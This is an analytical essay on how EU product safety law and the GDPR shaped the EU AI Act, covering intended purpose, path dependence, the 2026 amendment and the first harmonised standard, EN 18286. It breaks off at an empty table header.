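# How product safety and data protection law shaped the EU AI Act, and where they fail for general-purpose models

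## Product safety law, data protection law and path dependence

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems (such as those employers use to sift job applicants), and has separate rules for companies that build general-purpose models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules.

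Most of the Act's legal tools are older than chatbots. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the 2021 draft's wording came from a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. Several other elements came from data protection law. Lawmakers had designed the product rules for toys, lifts and gas boilers, and the data protection rules for files of customer records. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) criticise the draft for relying on the "intended purpose" of each system when systems with no such purpose were already on the market, and call this an illustration of path dependence. Whether they are right depends on what the older laws do and on what "path dependence" means, which is less settled than the term's popularity suggests.

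### The New Approach and the 2008 framework

European countries long regulated dangerous goods under separate national rules, so a product lawful in one country could be unlawful in another. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, first tried to solve this with long, detailed technical texts, each covering one type of product. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the standard handbook on the subject, attributes the detail to officials' lack of confidence in business on health and safety. Until 1986, every member state had to agree to each text. In March 1985 Paul Channon, then a British trade minister, told Parliament that harmonisation had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

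By then a court case had suggested another method. West Germany had refused to let the retailer Rewe sell Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained less alcohol than German rules required of a liqueur. In 1979 the Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, ruled against Germany. It held that a country must in principle admit goods lawfully sold in another member state, and may block them only to serve a legitimate public interest, by proportionate means. The European Commission concluded that European legislation needed to contain only "essential requirements", since only a breach of those could justify keeping a product out.

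The Council (1985), in which national ministers sit, turned that lesson into policy in its *Resolution on a new approach to technical harmonization and standards*. Under this New Approach, directives would set only the essential safety requirements, and standards organisations, chiefly the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, would write the technical specifications. These specifications would be voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that products made to them met the law. A manufacturer that did not follow them would have to prove that its product complied. The resolution also generally barred governments from checking products before sale, leaving them to spot-check goods already on the market.

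Requirements and standards alone did not make countries trust one another's products, so around 1990 the Council added a menu of assessment procedures known as modules. In 2008 the EU combined these elements in the New Legislative Framework, or NLF. Part of it, Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, binds states and companies directly. It covers accreditation (the vetting of testing bodies) and the meaning of the CE mark. It also covered market surveillance, the policing of goods on sale, until Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 replaced those rules in July 2021.

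The other part is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which binds no company or government. It is a template of definitions, duties and procedures that the EU institutions promised to use whenever they write a product law. Lawmakers can copy the template without justification. They may also depart from it to suit a particular sector, but the European Parliament and Council added that "Any such departure should be justified."

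The New Approach spread widely. The European Commission counts about 27 directives that follow it, compared with about 700 older ones for industrial products, but each of the 27 covers a whole class of hazards, and often a whole industry.

### From requirement to CE mark

The EU's 2009 toy safety directive illustrates the sequence. It requires that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, be too large to swallow or inhale. This essential requirement sets a result without giving measurements. The measurements are in EN 71-1, a harmonised standard, which means that a European standards body wrote it at the Commission's request and the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The standard specifies a small test cylinder, and a part that fits entirely inside it fails. A toy that passes the standard's tests gets the presumption of conformity for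 the requirements that the standard covers.

The law then requires a conformity assessment before the product is sold. The modules for this assessment range from the maker controlling its own production to an outside body examining the design and auditing the maker's whole quality system. The European Parliament and Council told lawmakers to choose between modules according to the type of product and the degree of risk, and to avoid procedures too burdensome for that risk. A toy maker may do the entire assessment itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. If no such standard exists, or the maker prefers a design that departs from it, a notified body must examine a specimen. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them commercial, designated by a member state.

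The preference for self-assessment was deliberate. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the manufacturer knows the design and the production process in detail and is therefore best placed to assess them. Liability law stands behind the arrangement. A directive of 1985 makes the producer of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, with no need for the victim to prove fault, and the European Commission thinks this made authorities readier to accept a maker's own word. (A newer directive, which expressly covers software, replaces it for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.)

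The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the toy. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the toy meets all the applicable requirements and that the manufacturer takes full responsibility for its compliance. It is not an official seal of approval, and in many cases no official has seen the product.

Once it has the CE mark, the toy can go on sale throughout the EU. Market surveillance authorities can then test samples, demand the maker's test data and order a dangerous product off the market, even if it has the mark. If a dangerous toy followed the standard, the standard itself may be at fault. A member state or the Commission can object to the standard, and if it loses its place in the Official Journal, toys that follow it are no longer presumed to comply with the law.

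Product safety law still focuses mainly on the point when a product enters the market. The European Commission notes that authorities judge a product by the rules in force when it first became available. Anyone who later modifies a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. This rule assumes that modifications are occasional and that whoever makes them can be identified.

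A drug company cannot declare its own medicine safe. It must submit its laboratory and clinical trial results to a public authority and get authorisation before selling the drug. For many new drugs, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and the European Commission grants the authorisation. For others, a national agency does both. The authorisation covers particular illnesses and doses, and the company may not market the drug for anything else. In 2008, the European Parliament and Council listed medicines, along with food, chemicals and several other fields, among the sectors whose comprehensive legal systems gave grounds for a solution outside the template.

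EU law has therefore long relied on the maker to check some risky products before people use them, such as toasters, and on the state to check others, such as heart drugs. Neither approach is natural or inevitable. State checks take years and a great deal of money, but they catch some dangers that a maker would miss or play down. Self-assessment is quick and cheap, but it depends on requirements clear enough for an outsider to show later that the maker got them wrong.

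### How intended purpose selects the rules

Nobody can test whether a product is safe without knowing how people will use it. The Council's basic clause of 1985 therefore allowed products on the market only if they did not endanger people, animals or goods when properly installed and maintained and "used for the purposes for ...".

Boine and Rolnick illustrate the effect with geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders lay in the ground to reinforce or drain it. A manufacturer has to follow one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for a dam. The standards differ because under a road the fabric mainly has to keep layers of soil and stone apart beneath the weight of lorries, while in a dam it has to let water through for decades without letting the soil wash out.

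The numbers they give for the standards are wrong. EN 15382 and EN 13361 cover geosynthetic barriers, the watertight sheets that engineers use to keep water in or out. The geotextile standards are EN 13249 for roads and EN 13254 for reservoirs and dams. The argument still holds, because the rules for both products are divided by use in the same way. However, geotextiles are construction products, a field that the European Parliament and Council named in 2008 as needing its own version of the template. Their makers declare how the product performs on listed characteristics rather than that it is safe. In both versions, the product's purpose determines which characteristics matter.

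A product's quality also depends on its purpose. The EU's 2017 regulation on laboratory diagnostics defines a test kit's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer claims for it, so a kit can perform badly only relative to that claim. Sales law works similarly. Boine and Rolnick report that a French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The difference would hardly matter to most buyers, but this one wanted to enter the pony in competitions with a height limit.

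One weakness is that the manufacturer writes the statement of purpose, and so has some influence over which rules apply to the product. A seller could label a dangerous toy as a collector's item for adults. The Council saw the problem and said that directives protecting workers and consumers could extend the basic clause to foreseeable use. The toy directive does this by requiring toymakers to account for how children behave, including chewing things not meant to be chewed.

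The concept of intended purpose works well when a product's uses are few and fixed at the time of sale. A geotextile, for example, has perhaps a dozen uses, engineers know all of them, and it gains no new ones after it leaves the factory. The concept of foreseeable use adds a few more, such as mistakes and misuses that an experienced manufacturer could predict. Neither concept was meant for a product whose buyers are still discovering what it can be used for.

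### What the GDPR asks of a controller

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, also starts from purpose, but it regulates conduct rather than goods. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data (any information about an identifiable person). A hospital is a controller for its patients' records, as is a shop for its customer list.

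Under the rule of purpose limitation, a controller may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. For example, a gym that collects its members' addresses to send them bills may not pass the addresses to a health insurer. For less clear cases, the GDPR lists factors to weigh: how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive they are, how the reuse could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Reuse for scientific research or statistics counts as compatible if the controller takes suitable precautions. Two other rules also depend on the purpose, as Boine and Rolnick observe. The controller may collect only the data needed for that purpose, and the data must be accurate for it.

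The accuracy rule requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for their purpose, and to keep data up to date where necessary. An old address on a ten-year-old invoice is accurate because it records where the invoice was sent, but the same address in a debt collector's current file may send a bailiff to a stranger's door. People also have a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which assumes that the controller can find the record and change it.

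Accountability requires the controller to comply with the other data protection principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. An organisation that has kept no record of its reasons can therefore be in breach even if it has done nothing else wrong. The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly where it uses new technology. The assessment must describe the planned processing and its purposes, evaluate whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, estimate the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to deal with those risks. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. It must also carry out a review when the risks change.

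An impact assessment under the GDPR is a little like a conformity assessment. The first is done before processing starts and the second before a product is sold, and the responsible organisation usually does both itself. But the GDPR has no CE mark, and the controller's duties last as long as the processing does. A controller that changes its purpose has to justify the change even if it has sold nothing. Controllers also mostly lack technical standards to follow, so they must argue from the GDPR's principles to their own case, and a regulator or court may disagree years later. Product law gives more certainty and the GDPR adapts better to change, but both depend on someone being able to state the purpose at the outset.

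### Path dependence in its own literature

George Stephenson, the British engineer, built early railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that Stephenson kept the gauge he had used on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, rather than working out the best width for a steam railway. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's today because each new line needed to connect with existing lines.

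Puffert uses such cases to define path dependence as a process in which outcomes depend on earlier outcomes and not simply on present conditions, so a choice can long outlast the temporary reasons for it. The economist David (1985), whose *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example, argues that three conditions make path dependence likely: the parts of a system have to fit one another, each user gains when more people use the same technique, and past investment is hard to undo.

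Political scientists borrowed the idea and used it more loosely. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) found two meanings in use. The broad meaning is that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything and explains very little. The narrow meaning, which Pierson adopts from the political scientist Margaret Levi, is that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high", and each further step makes the next step in the same direction more likely.

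Pierson illustrates the narrow meaning with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red balls settles at a value that nobody could have predicted. The early draws, which are largely luck, determine most of the result, and the later ones barely change it. If the first three draws are red, the next has a four in five chance of being red, even though red is no better than black. This matters for the argument about law because a path-dependent result may be good or bad, and its survival is not evidence of either.

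The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that history leaves traces, but doubted that people stay stuck with an inferior arrangement they could profitably change. If changing an arrangement costs more than it would gain, they argued, it is the best one available, however clumsy it looks. They also disputed the evidence against the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, citing ergonomic studies that give the rival Dvorak keyboard an advantage of two to six percent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds QWERTY a highly efficient answer to the problems of its time. Puffert replies that in most of the interesting cases, people could not foresee how the choices would turn out, and so could not steer the outcome. This seems right, and it makes path dependence a less damning charge, since people can end up on a poor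 path without anyone having been foolish.

In law, path dependence applies most obviously to the common law of England and America, where courts follow precedent. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* defines it by the central insight that the path leading to a decision shapes that decision "in specific and systematic ways", and describes the duty to follow precedent as explicitly path-dependent. EU legislators have no such duty and can, at least in theory, write a new regulation from scratch. Legal scholars have had to look for other mechanisms of path dependence in systems built on statutes, as in *Path Dependence and German Corporate Law*.

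Path dependence can arise because departing from an earlier decision is burdensome. The 2008 template has this effect, since anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify doing so. Path dependence can also arise from habit. On his first railway, Stephenson could have dropped the old gauge at little expense, but he seems simply to have used what he knew. A definition that suits legislation has to cover both causes, so path dependence here means that earlier decisions shape a present one because departing from them has become burdensome or hard to imagine.

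### Telling path dependence from a reasoned choice

Lawmakers may also reuse an old design because it is a good one, which from outside looks the same as path dependence. Three tests help to tell the two apart.

A claim of path dependence first requires an alternative that lawmakers could have known about and adopted at the time. For product rules there has always been at least one, the authorisation system used for medicines. How lawmakers treated the alternative matters more than the fact that it existed. If the record shows that they compared the options and gave reasons, that is good evidence that they made a choice. The lack of such a record is weaker evidence that they did not, since people often leave out reasons they think obvious.

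Another test is whether the design has outlived its reasons. The railway gauge has, since nobody now needs rails that suit a horse-drawn coal cart. The question is unusually easy to ask of the New Approach because the Council wrote down the conditions under which the method would make sense. It must be possible to separate essential requirements from manufacturing specifications, standards bodies must be able to cover the field now or soon, and the products should be alike enough to share a set of requirements. The European Commission repeated all three conditions in 2022. The Council also suggested that the method suited safety better than health, where protecting the public might require so many detailed rules that leaving the detail to standards would make "little sense". The same conditions apply when judging whether the method suits a new kind of product.

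The remaining test is how hard the design would be to reverse. Part of the difficulty is institutional. Europe now has standards committees, notified bodies, accreditation agencies and surveillance authorities that fit together and work to the same template, and officials and lawyers who have spent their careers in it. Levi and Pierson treat great difficulty of reversal as the sign of a path-dependent process, but Liebowitz and Margolis would insist that it is also a good reason to keep a design. The difficulty therefore shows how firmly a design is established, but not whether it was right to adopt it.

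By these tests, the renewal of the New Approach in 2008 was mostly a reasoned choice. Legislators had the medicines model as an alternative, and they explained why some sectors should keep their own systems. The Commission had consulted widely from 2002. The original reason for the method, free trade in industrial goods without 700 more directives, still held. Abandoning the method would certainly have been costly by then, but nobody needed that argument to justify keeping it. The same design could fare differently when lawmakers apply it to something that fits the conditions of 1985 less well.

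A legal design is easiest to abandon just before a new law adopts it, and gets harder to abandon with every standard, certificate and court ruling that follows. Estimates of how hard it would be to replace a law's design today will therefore overstate how hard it would have been for the drafters to choose a different one.

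## The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking the European Parliament's approval to lead the European Commission, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission drafts EU laws, which the Parliament and the Council then amend and adopt. The Commission missed the deadline. On 19 February 2020 it published a White Paper setting out policy options for public comment, and the draft law followed on 21 April 2021.

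In 2018 the Commission set up a group of 52 experts, whose voluntary ethics guidelines of April 2019 named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and technical robustness. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal, the draft's mandatory requirements derive from those guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out through a checklist. The substance of the mandatory requirements therefore owes little to product safety law for goods such as toys and lifts. One of the guidelines' seven requirements, on societal and environmental well-being, has no counterpart among the mandatory rules.

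The White Paper addressed which systems should face binding rules at all. Boine and Rolnick quote its test, under which an application was generally high-risk if both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. A hospital's appointment software would generally not qualify, because healthcare is a risky sector but a fault in the software would not normally endanger anyone. The Commission made a few exceptions, such as recruitment, which it treated as high-risk in every sector.

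The consultation on the White Paper closed on 14 June 2020 with 1,215 contributions. Most respondents supported the risk-based approach. More than half of those who commented on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted developers to assess their own high-risk systems before release and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards, which is how the New Approach divides the work. In December 2020 the Commission's internal review panel rejected the impact assessment for the AI proposal. It approved a revised version a month before the proposal was published.

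The Commission's April 2021 proposal replaced the two-part test with a list of specific uses, but classification still depended on intended purpose. The Commission justified this as "in line with existing product safety legislation".

### Why the legal basis favoured a product law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. To use Article 114, the European Commission had to show that national laws were dividing the market or soon would. It wrote that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that differences between those rules would obstruct trade in products and services that contain AI.

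Product safety law was an obvious model, since it had long removed such obstacles for goods. The toy directive rests on the same treaty power, which had a different article number at the time. Following this model, the Commission could make the protection of rights a condition of sale, just as a law on toys does with the absence of small parts.

Article 114 made a product law easy to justify, but it could also have supported other designs. The EU's medicines legislation, under which a public authority approves each drug, uses the same power. So does the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates the conduct of online platforms and has no CE mark. The Commission relied on Article 16, the treaty's data protection article, for the limits on police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in the street.

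### Which provisions came from where

| Provision | Origin | In the 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad requirements, harmonised standards, presumption of conformity | 2008 Decision | Yes |
| Conformity assessment, notified bodies, CE mark | 2008 Decision | Yes |
| Duties for importers and distributors | 2008 Decision | Yes |
| Fines tied to worldwide turnover | Data protection law | Yes |
| Reach to companies outside the EU | Data protection law | Yes |
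| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection law | No |
| Right to an explanation of some decisions | Data protection law | No |
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) | British financial regulation | Yes |
| Banned practices | New | Yes |
| List of high-risk uses | New | Yes |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | New | Yes |
| Rules for general-purpose models | New | No |

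Some of the proposal's provisions can't be traced to a single source. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, and Arthur Cox's *The EU's New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a law firm's briefing, gives the proposal's ceiling as 6% or €30 million, whichever is higher. (The final Act raised it to 7% or €35 million.) But EU competition law had tied fines to turnover for decades before the GDPR. Product law already covers foreign goods, because someone has to import them. The Act can also apply to a company abroad that sells nothing in the EU, if people in the EU use its system's output, and this is closer to the GDPR.

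In 2021 the EU's data protection regulators objected that the proposal, like other product laws, made only providers responsible for reducing risk, although the organisation that uses a system is sometimes better placed to do it. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) attributes the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the Act to that objection.

Article 27 obliges certain deployers to carry out the assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what specific harm it could do to them and who will oversee it. They must also explain what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty resembles the GDPR's impact assessment but is weaker. A controller under the GDPR must consult the regulator if a high risk remains, while a deployer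 under the AI Act only has to send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty also binds far fewer organisations, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes as a narrow class made up mainly of public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It covers firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, but not a private company that uses AI to sort job applications, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list.

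### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can become high-risk through an existing product law. This happens if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside body to assess the product. An example is software that stops a lift when it detects a fault. The AI Act therefore relies on a judgement about risk that lawmakers made in an earlier statute, usually without considering AI.

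The other route is a list of uses in what is now Annex III, grouped into eight areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration. The list includes software for marking exams, scoring borrowers and examining asylum claims. The European Commission said the risks of these uses had already materialised or were likely to do so in the near future.

The two routes lead to different checks. AI in a regulated product, such as a lift, must go through the outside assessment that the product needs anyway. For the listed uses, providers mostly assess their own systems, including software for asylum decisions. Biometric systems are the only ones on the list that may need a notified body. Kaminski and Selbst take this difference as a sign that the Act puts health and safety ahead of fundamental rights.

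Annex I, which the 2021 proposal numbered as Annex II, lists the product laws for the first route in two sections. Section A holds laws built on the New Legislative Framework, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to these products, and whoever assesses the product checks them at the same time. Section B holds mostly "Old Approach" laws, such as those on cars and aircraft, which set detailed rules and require public authorities to approve designs before sale. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to these products, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under these laws. The drafters thus kept state approval where it already existed and used self-assessment for most of the AI that no product law covered.

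### The 2026 change for regulated products

By 2026 manufacturers faced the prospect of two overlapping sets of rules for the same machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dealt with this by moving the law on machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide from a French body concerned with workplace accidents, explains that as a result the AI Act's technical obligations no longer apply to machinery.

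The obligations are supposed to return through the machinery law. The Commission must add requirements to that law that match the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and incident reports. It must do this through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the postponed date for AI in other regulated products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

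The machinery law follows the New Legislative Framework, so Section B no longer contains only Old Approach laws. By moving it there, lawmakers loosened part of the inherited structure within two years of the Act's entry into force. But they moved machinery to another product law, and the maker of a factory robot must still show that the robot is safe.

Manufacturers of other Section A products may get some relief too. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because the product's own law protects people at least as well. It may not use this power to reduce the overall level of protection.

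Parliament and the Council also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", because they feared that the old one made too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union lists user assistance, performance optimisation and convenience among the functions that do not count. Software that stops a robot arm when a worker comes close would be a safety component, while software that schedules the arm's movements to save electricity would probably not be. The provider's stated purpose matters more than before, but it does not settle the question, because a component also counts if its failure would endanger people. Scheduling software that could swing the arm into a worker might therefore still qualify.

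### Two accounts of path dependence

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, see the law as a hybrid of two traditions, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and argue that the combination can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between them. They analyse the Act through three themes from the literature on law and technology. The first is the pacing problem, the tendency of law to fall behind the technology it governs. The second is the "regulatory lens", the legal categories through which lawmakers view something new; an earlier version of the article used a mismatch between means and ends instead. The third is institutional path dependence, the tendency of existing authorities and procedures to shape the next law and carry over practices developed for earlier subjects.

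Reusing the old institutions gave the EU and its member states the benefit of decades of expertise, and of a product safety system with an international reputation that had inspired rules in other countries, as Almada (2025) points out in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*. These advantages were a good reason to choose the design, but they existed only because the EU had already invested in product law. This is an instance of the process Pierson describes, in which each step along a path makes the next one more attractive. Kaminski and Selbst contrast this with data protection. Some European countries had data protection laws from the 1970s and the EU had a directive from the 1990s, so the GDPR's drafters could build on both. The AI Act took three years and had no such predecessor, which made borrowing from another field more tempting.

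Boine and Rolnick trace a much shorter path, from the White Paper to the proposal fourteen months later. They note that in 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that display "intelligent behaviour" and act with some autonomy. By 2021 it described AI as software that produces outputs for human-defined objectives. They attribute the change to scandals about statistical tools. US courts had used COMPAS, a program that needs only five or six variables, to score defendants' risk of reoffending, and journalists found it biased against Black defendants. The firm Cambridge Analytica had inferred people's personality traits from their Facebook likes to target political advertising.

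In Boine and Rolnick's view, these cases left policymakers with three mistaken ideas: that AI is dangerous only in sensitive settings, that it harms only individuals, and that the harm comes from flawed data. The concept of intended purpose suits tools like COMPAS, which do one job, but not OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-3, which could draft a letter, write computer code or answer a medical question. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, yet the Commission kept the White Paper's approach. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence.

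OpenAI at first gave access to GPT-3 only to people it selected from a waiting list, and the term "foundation model", for a large model that others adapt to many tasks, dates from August 2021, four months after the Commission's proposal. The Commission could still have seen the problem with general-purpose models by April 2021, but it had no tested law to copy for them, as it did for medicines. It had also decided to regulate known risks first, which is a defensible policy.

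The Commission's reasons for the rest of the design are better evidence of how deliberate its choices were. It compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI, which differed in how many systems they covered and how strictly. None was an authorisation system like the one for medicines. The Commission did defend self-assessment on its merits, arguing that the sector was innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, so that part looks like a reasoned choice. But it gave little reason in its memorandum for relying on intended purpose beyond consistency with older law, which suggests it may have found the alternative hard to imagine.

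### AI as a product or as part of a bureaucracy

Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act treats AI systems as if they were lifts or toys, when many of them are part of the way an organisation makes decisions about people. This objection would hold even if every AI system had one clear purpose. Suppose a city uses software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. A product inspector would check whether the software is as accurate as its maker claims and has the right documents. The software could pass that inspection even if the city gave claimants no reasons, no chance to reply and no appeal, which are the safeguards a specialist in administrative law would look for.

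The choice affects what counts as acceptable. A product regulator can tolerate some remaining risk and order a recall if too many people get hurt. European courts usually decide whether someone violated a fundamental right, whatever the average level of harm. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the IACL-AIDC constitutional law blog, adds that product rules have so far rested on measurable criteria, such as limits on chemicals, and that the AI Act contains almost no quantified criteria.

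The choice also affects who enforces the law. Finland planned to rely on its existing product authorities, with the transport and communications agency as the point of contact, while Italy chose its cybersecurity agency. Member states may instead pick a body with more experience of rights, as Luxembourg and Malta did with their data protection authorities. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to the regulator, sue it if the answer is unsatisfactory, or sue the controller. National courts then refer hard questions to the Court of Justice, which has used such cases to interpret the GDPR in the light of fundamental rights. The AI Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority but no right to sue it, so whether they can sue depends on national law. Kaminski and Selbst expect fewer cases about rights to reach the Court as a result.

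The usual answer is that the AI Act was never meant to work alone, since the GDPR, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and anti-discrimination laws still apply. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the product approach. The EU has had a harmonised product liability law since 1985, and its replacement covers software, so they are wrong to write that the EU has none to back up this approach. The new law compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for a claimant whom the city's software wrongly marked as a likely fraudster.

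### Whether the Act can adapt

The European Commission anticipated the complaint that a product law would age badly. It called the proposal future-proof "in its fundamental regulatory choices" and pointed to parts that could change without a new law. The Commission could update the annex listing the techniques that counted as AI, and it could add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act. Harmonised standards would supply the technical detail, and standards bodies could revise them as engineering improved. The argument is serious because the same division between stable goals and changeable detail had kept the toy safety rules usable for decades.

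The Commission took comments on the proposal until August 2021. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, observed that the New Legislative Framework's principles would place most duties on providers, and objected to how this worked for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, warned that the draft did not properly address systems with no single purpose. By November 2021 the member state chairing the Council's talks had proposed an article on "general purpose AI systems". ChatGPT's popularity may have surprised EU legislators in 2023, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, but the gap in the draft was already known. After months of negotiation, the Council had agreed a text with provisions on general-purpose systems six days after ChatGPT's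 release.

None of the draft's flexible parts could have closed that gap. Updating the list of techniques would not have helped, since GPT-3 was already AI under the draft's definition. The Commission could add specific uses to the high-risk list, such as another kind of recruitment software, but only within the areas already named, and a model with thousands of uses has no single use to list. Standards can explain how to meet a requirement, but they cannot extend it to a system that the law does not classify as high-risk.

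Larger changes have needed new legislation, such as the 2026 amendment that moved machinery and redefined safety components. *LLMs Meet the AI Act*, a 2025 article, warns that lawmakers may revise the Act too often in trying to keep up with the technology. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) is more hopeful about the authorities that apply it, and argues that they must learn quickly from experience because methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are much less mature than those for physical safety. The legislators eventually wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models and left conformity assessment out of it.

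## The harmonised standards for the AI Act

For high-risk systems, lawmakers left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as they do for toys. The Act's own requirements are very broad: Article 15, for example, demands "an appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no figure for any kind of system. A company that sells software for sifting job applications needs to know what counts as appropriate, how to measure it and what records to keep, and the Act leaves most of that to standards. At the start of December 2026, only one of these standards was in place.

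### Two requests and two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission formally asked them to write harmonised standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final text of the Act and gave them until August. *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, records that they missed that deadline too.

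Some of the delay was predictable, because a European standard commonly takes about three years to write and the committee had less than two years to cover ten subjects. It also spent its first months working towards a law that Parliament and the Council were still rewriting.

In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and objected to their level of detail, structure and scope, and to how they fitted together. The Commission used a checklist for products in general that it had agreed with the standards bodies. Under the checklist, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence of the company that makes it. A standard should also avoid interpreting the law.

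The test cylinder for small toy parts easily meets the criteria on this checklist, but meeting them is much harder for a standard on human oversight. Whether an official can really overrule software that recommends refusing a benefit depends on the official's workload, training and boss, which no laboratory can reproduce. It is also difficult to write anything useful about "appropriate" oversight without interpreting the word.

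The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, for the Act's rules on quality management. It rejected the standard because its concept of risk and its overall objective were too different from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a bank's scoring tool wrongly turns down thousands of creditworthy people and none of them complains, the bank's objectives may hardly suffer, even though the harm the Act is meant to prevent has already happened.

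A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then a formal vote by those bodies. By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had decided that the delayed AI drafts could skip the formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage was favourable.

### What the first standard covers

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, went out for comment that same month. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal in October. The standard applied from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard under the Act and came nearly three and a half years after the first request.

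CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, meaning the written policies and procedures by which a company controls its own work. These must cover, among other things, design control, testing before and after development, data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and which managers are responsible for what. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, expects it to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

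That is optimistic, because the presumption extends only to what the standard covers. An authority must presume that a company following EN 18286 has a proper quality management system, but it need not presume that the company's recruitment software is accurate or treats men and women alike. A company can have an excellent procedure for testing its software and still sell bad software.

It makes sense that this standard came first. Quality management has been a subject of international standards since the 1980s, and the procedures are much the same whether a firm makes software or ball bearings. The drafts on the AI system itself have less to borrow from. European Parliament Research reported in October 2026 that the rest of the programme was still in development. The main drafts are:

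| Subject | Draft | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
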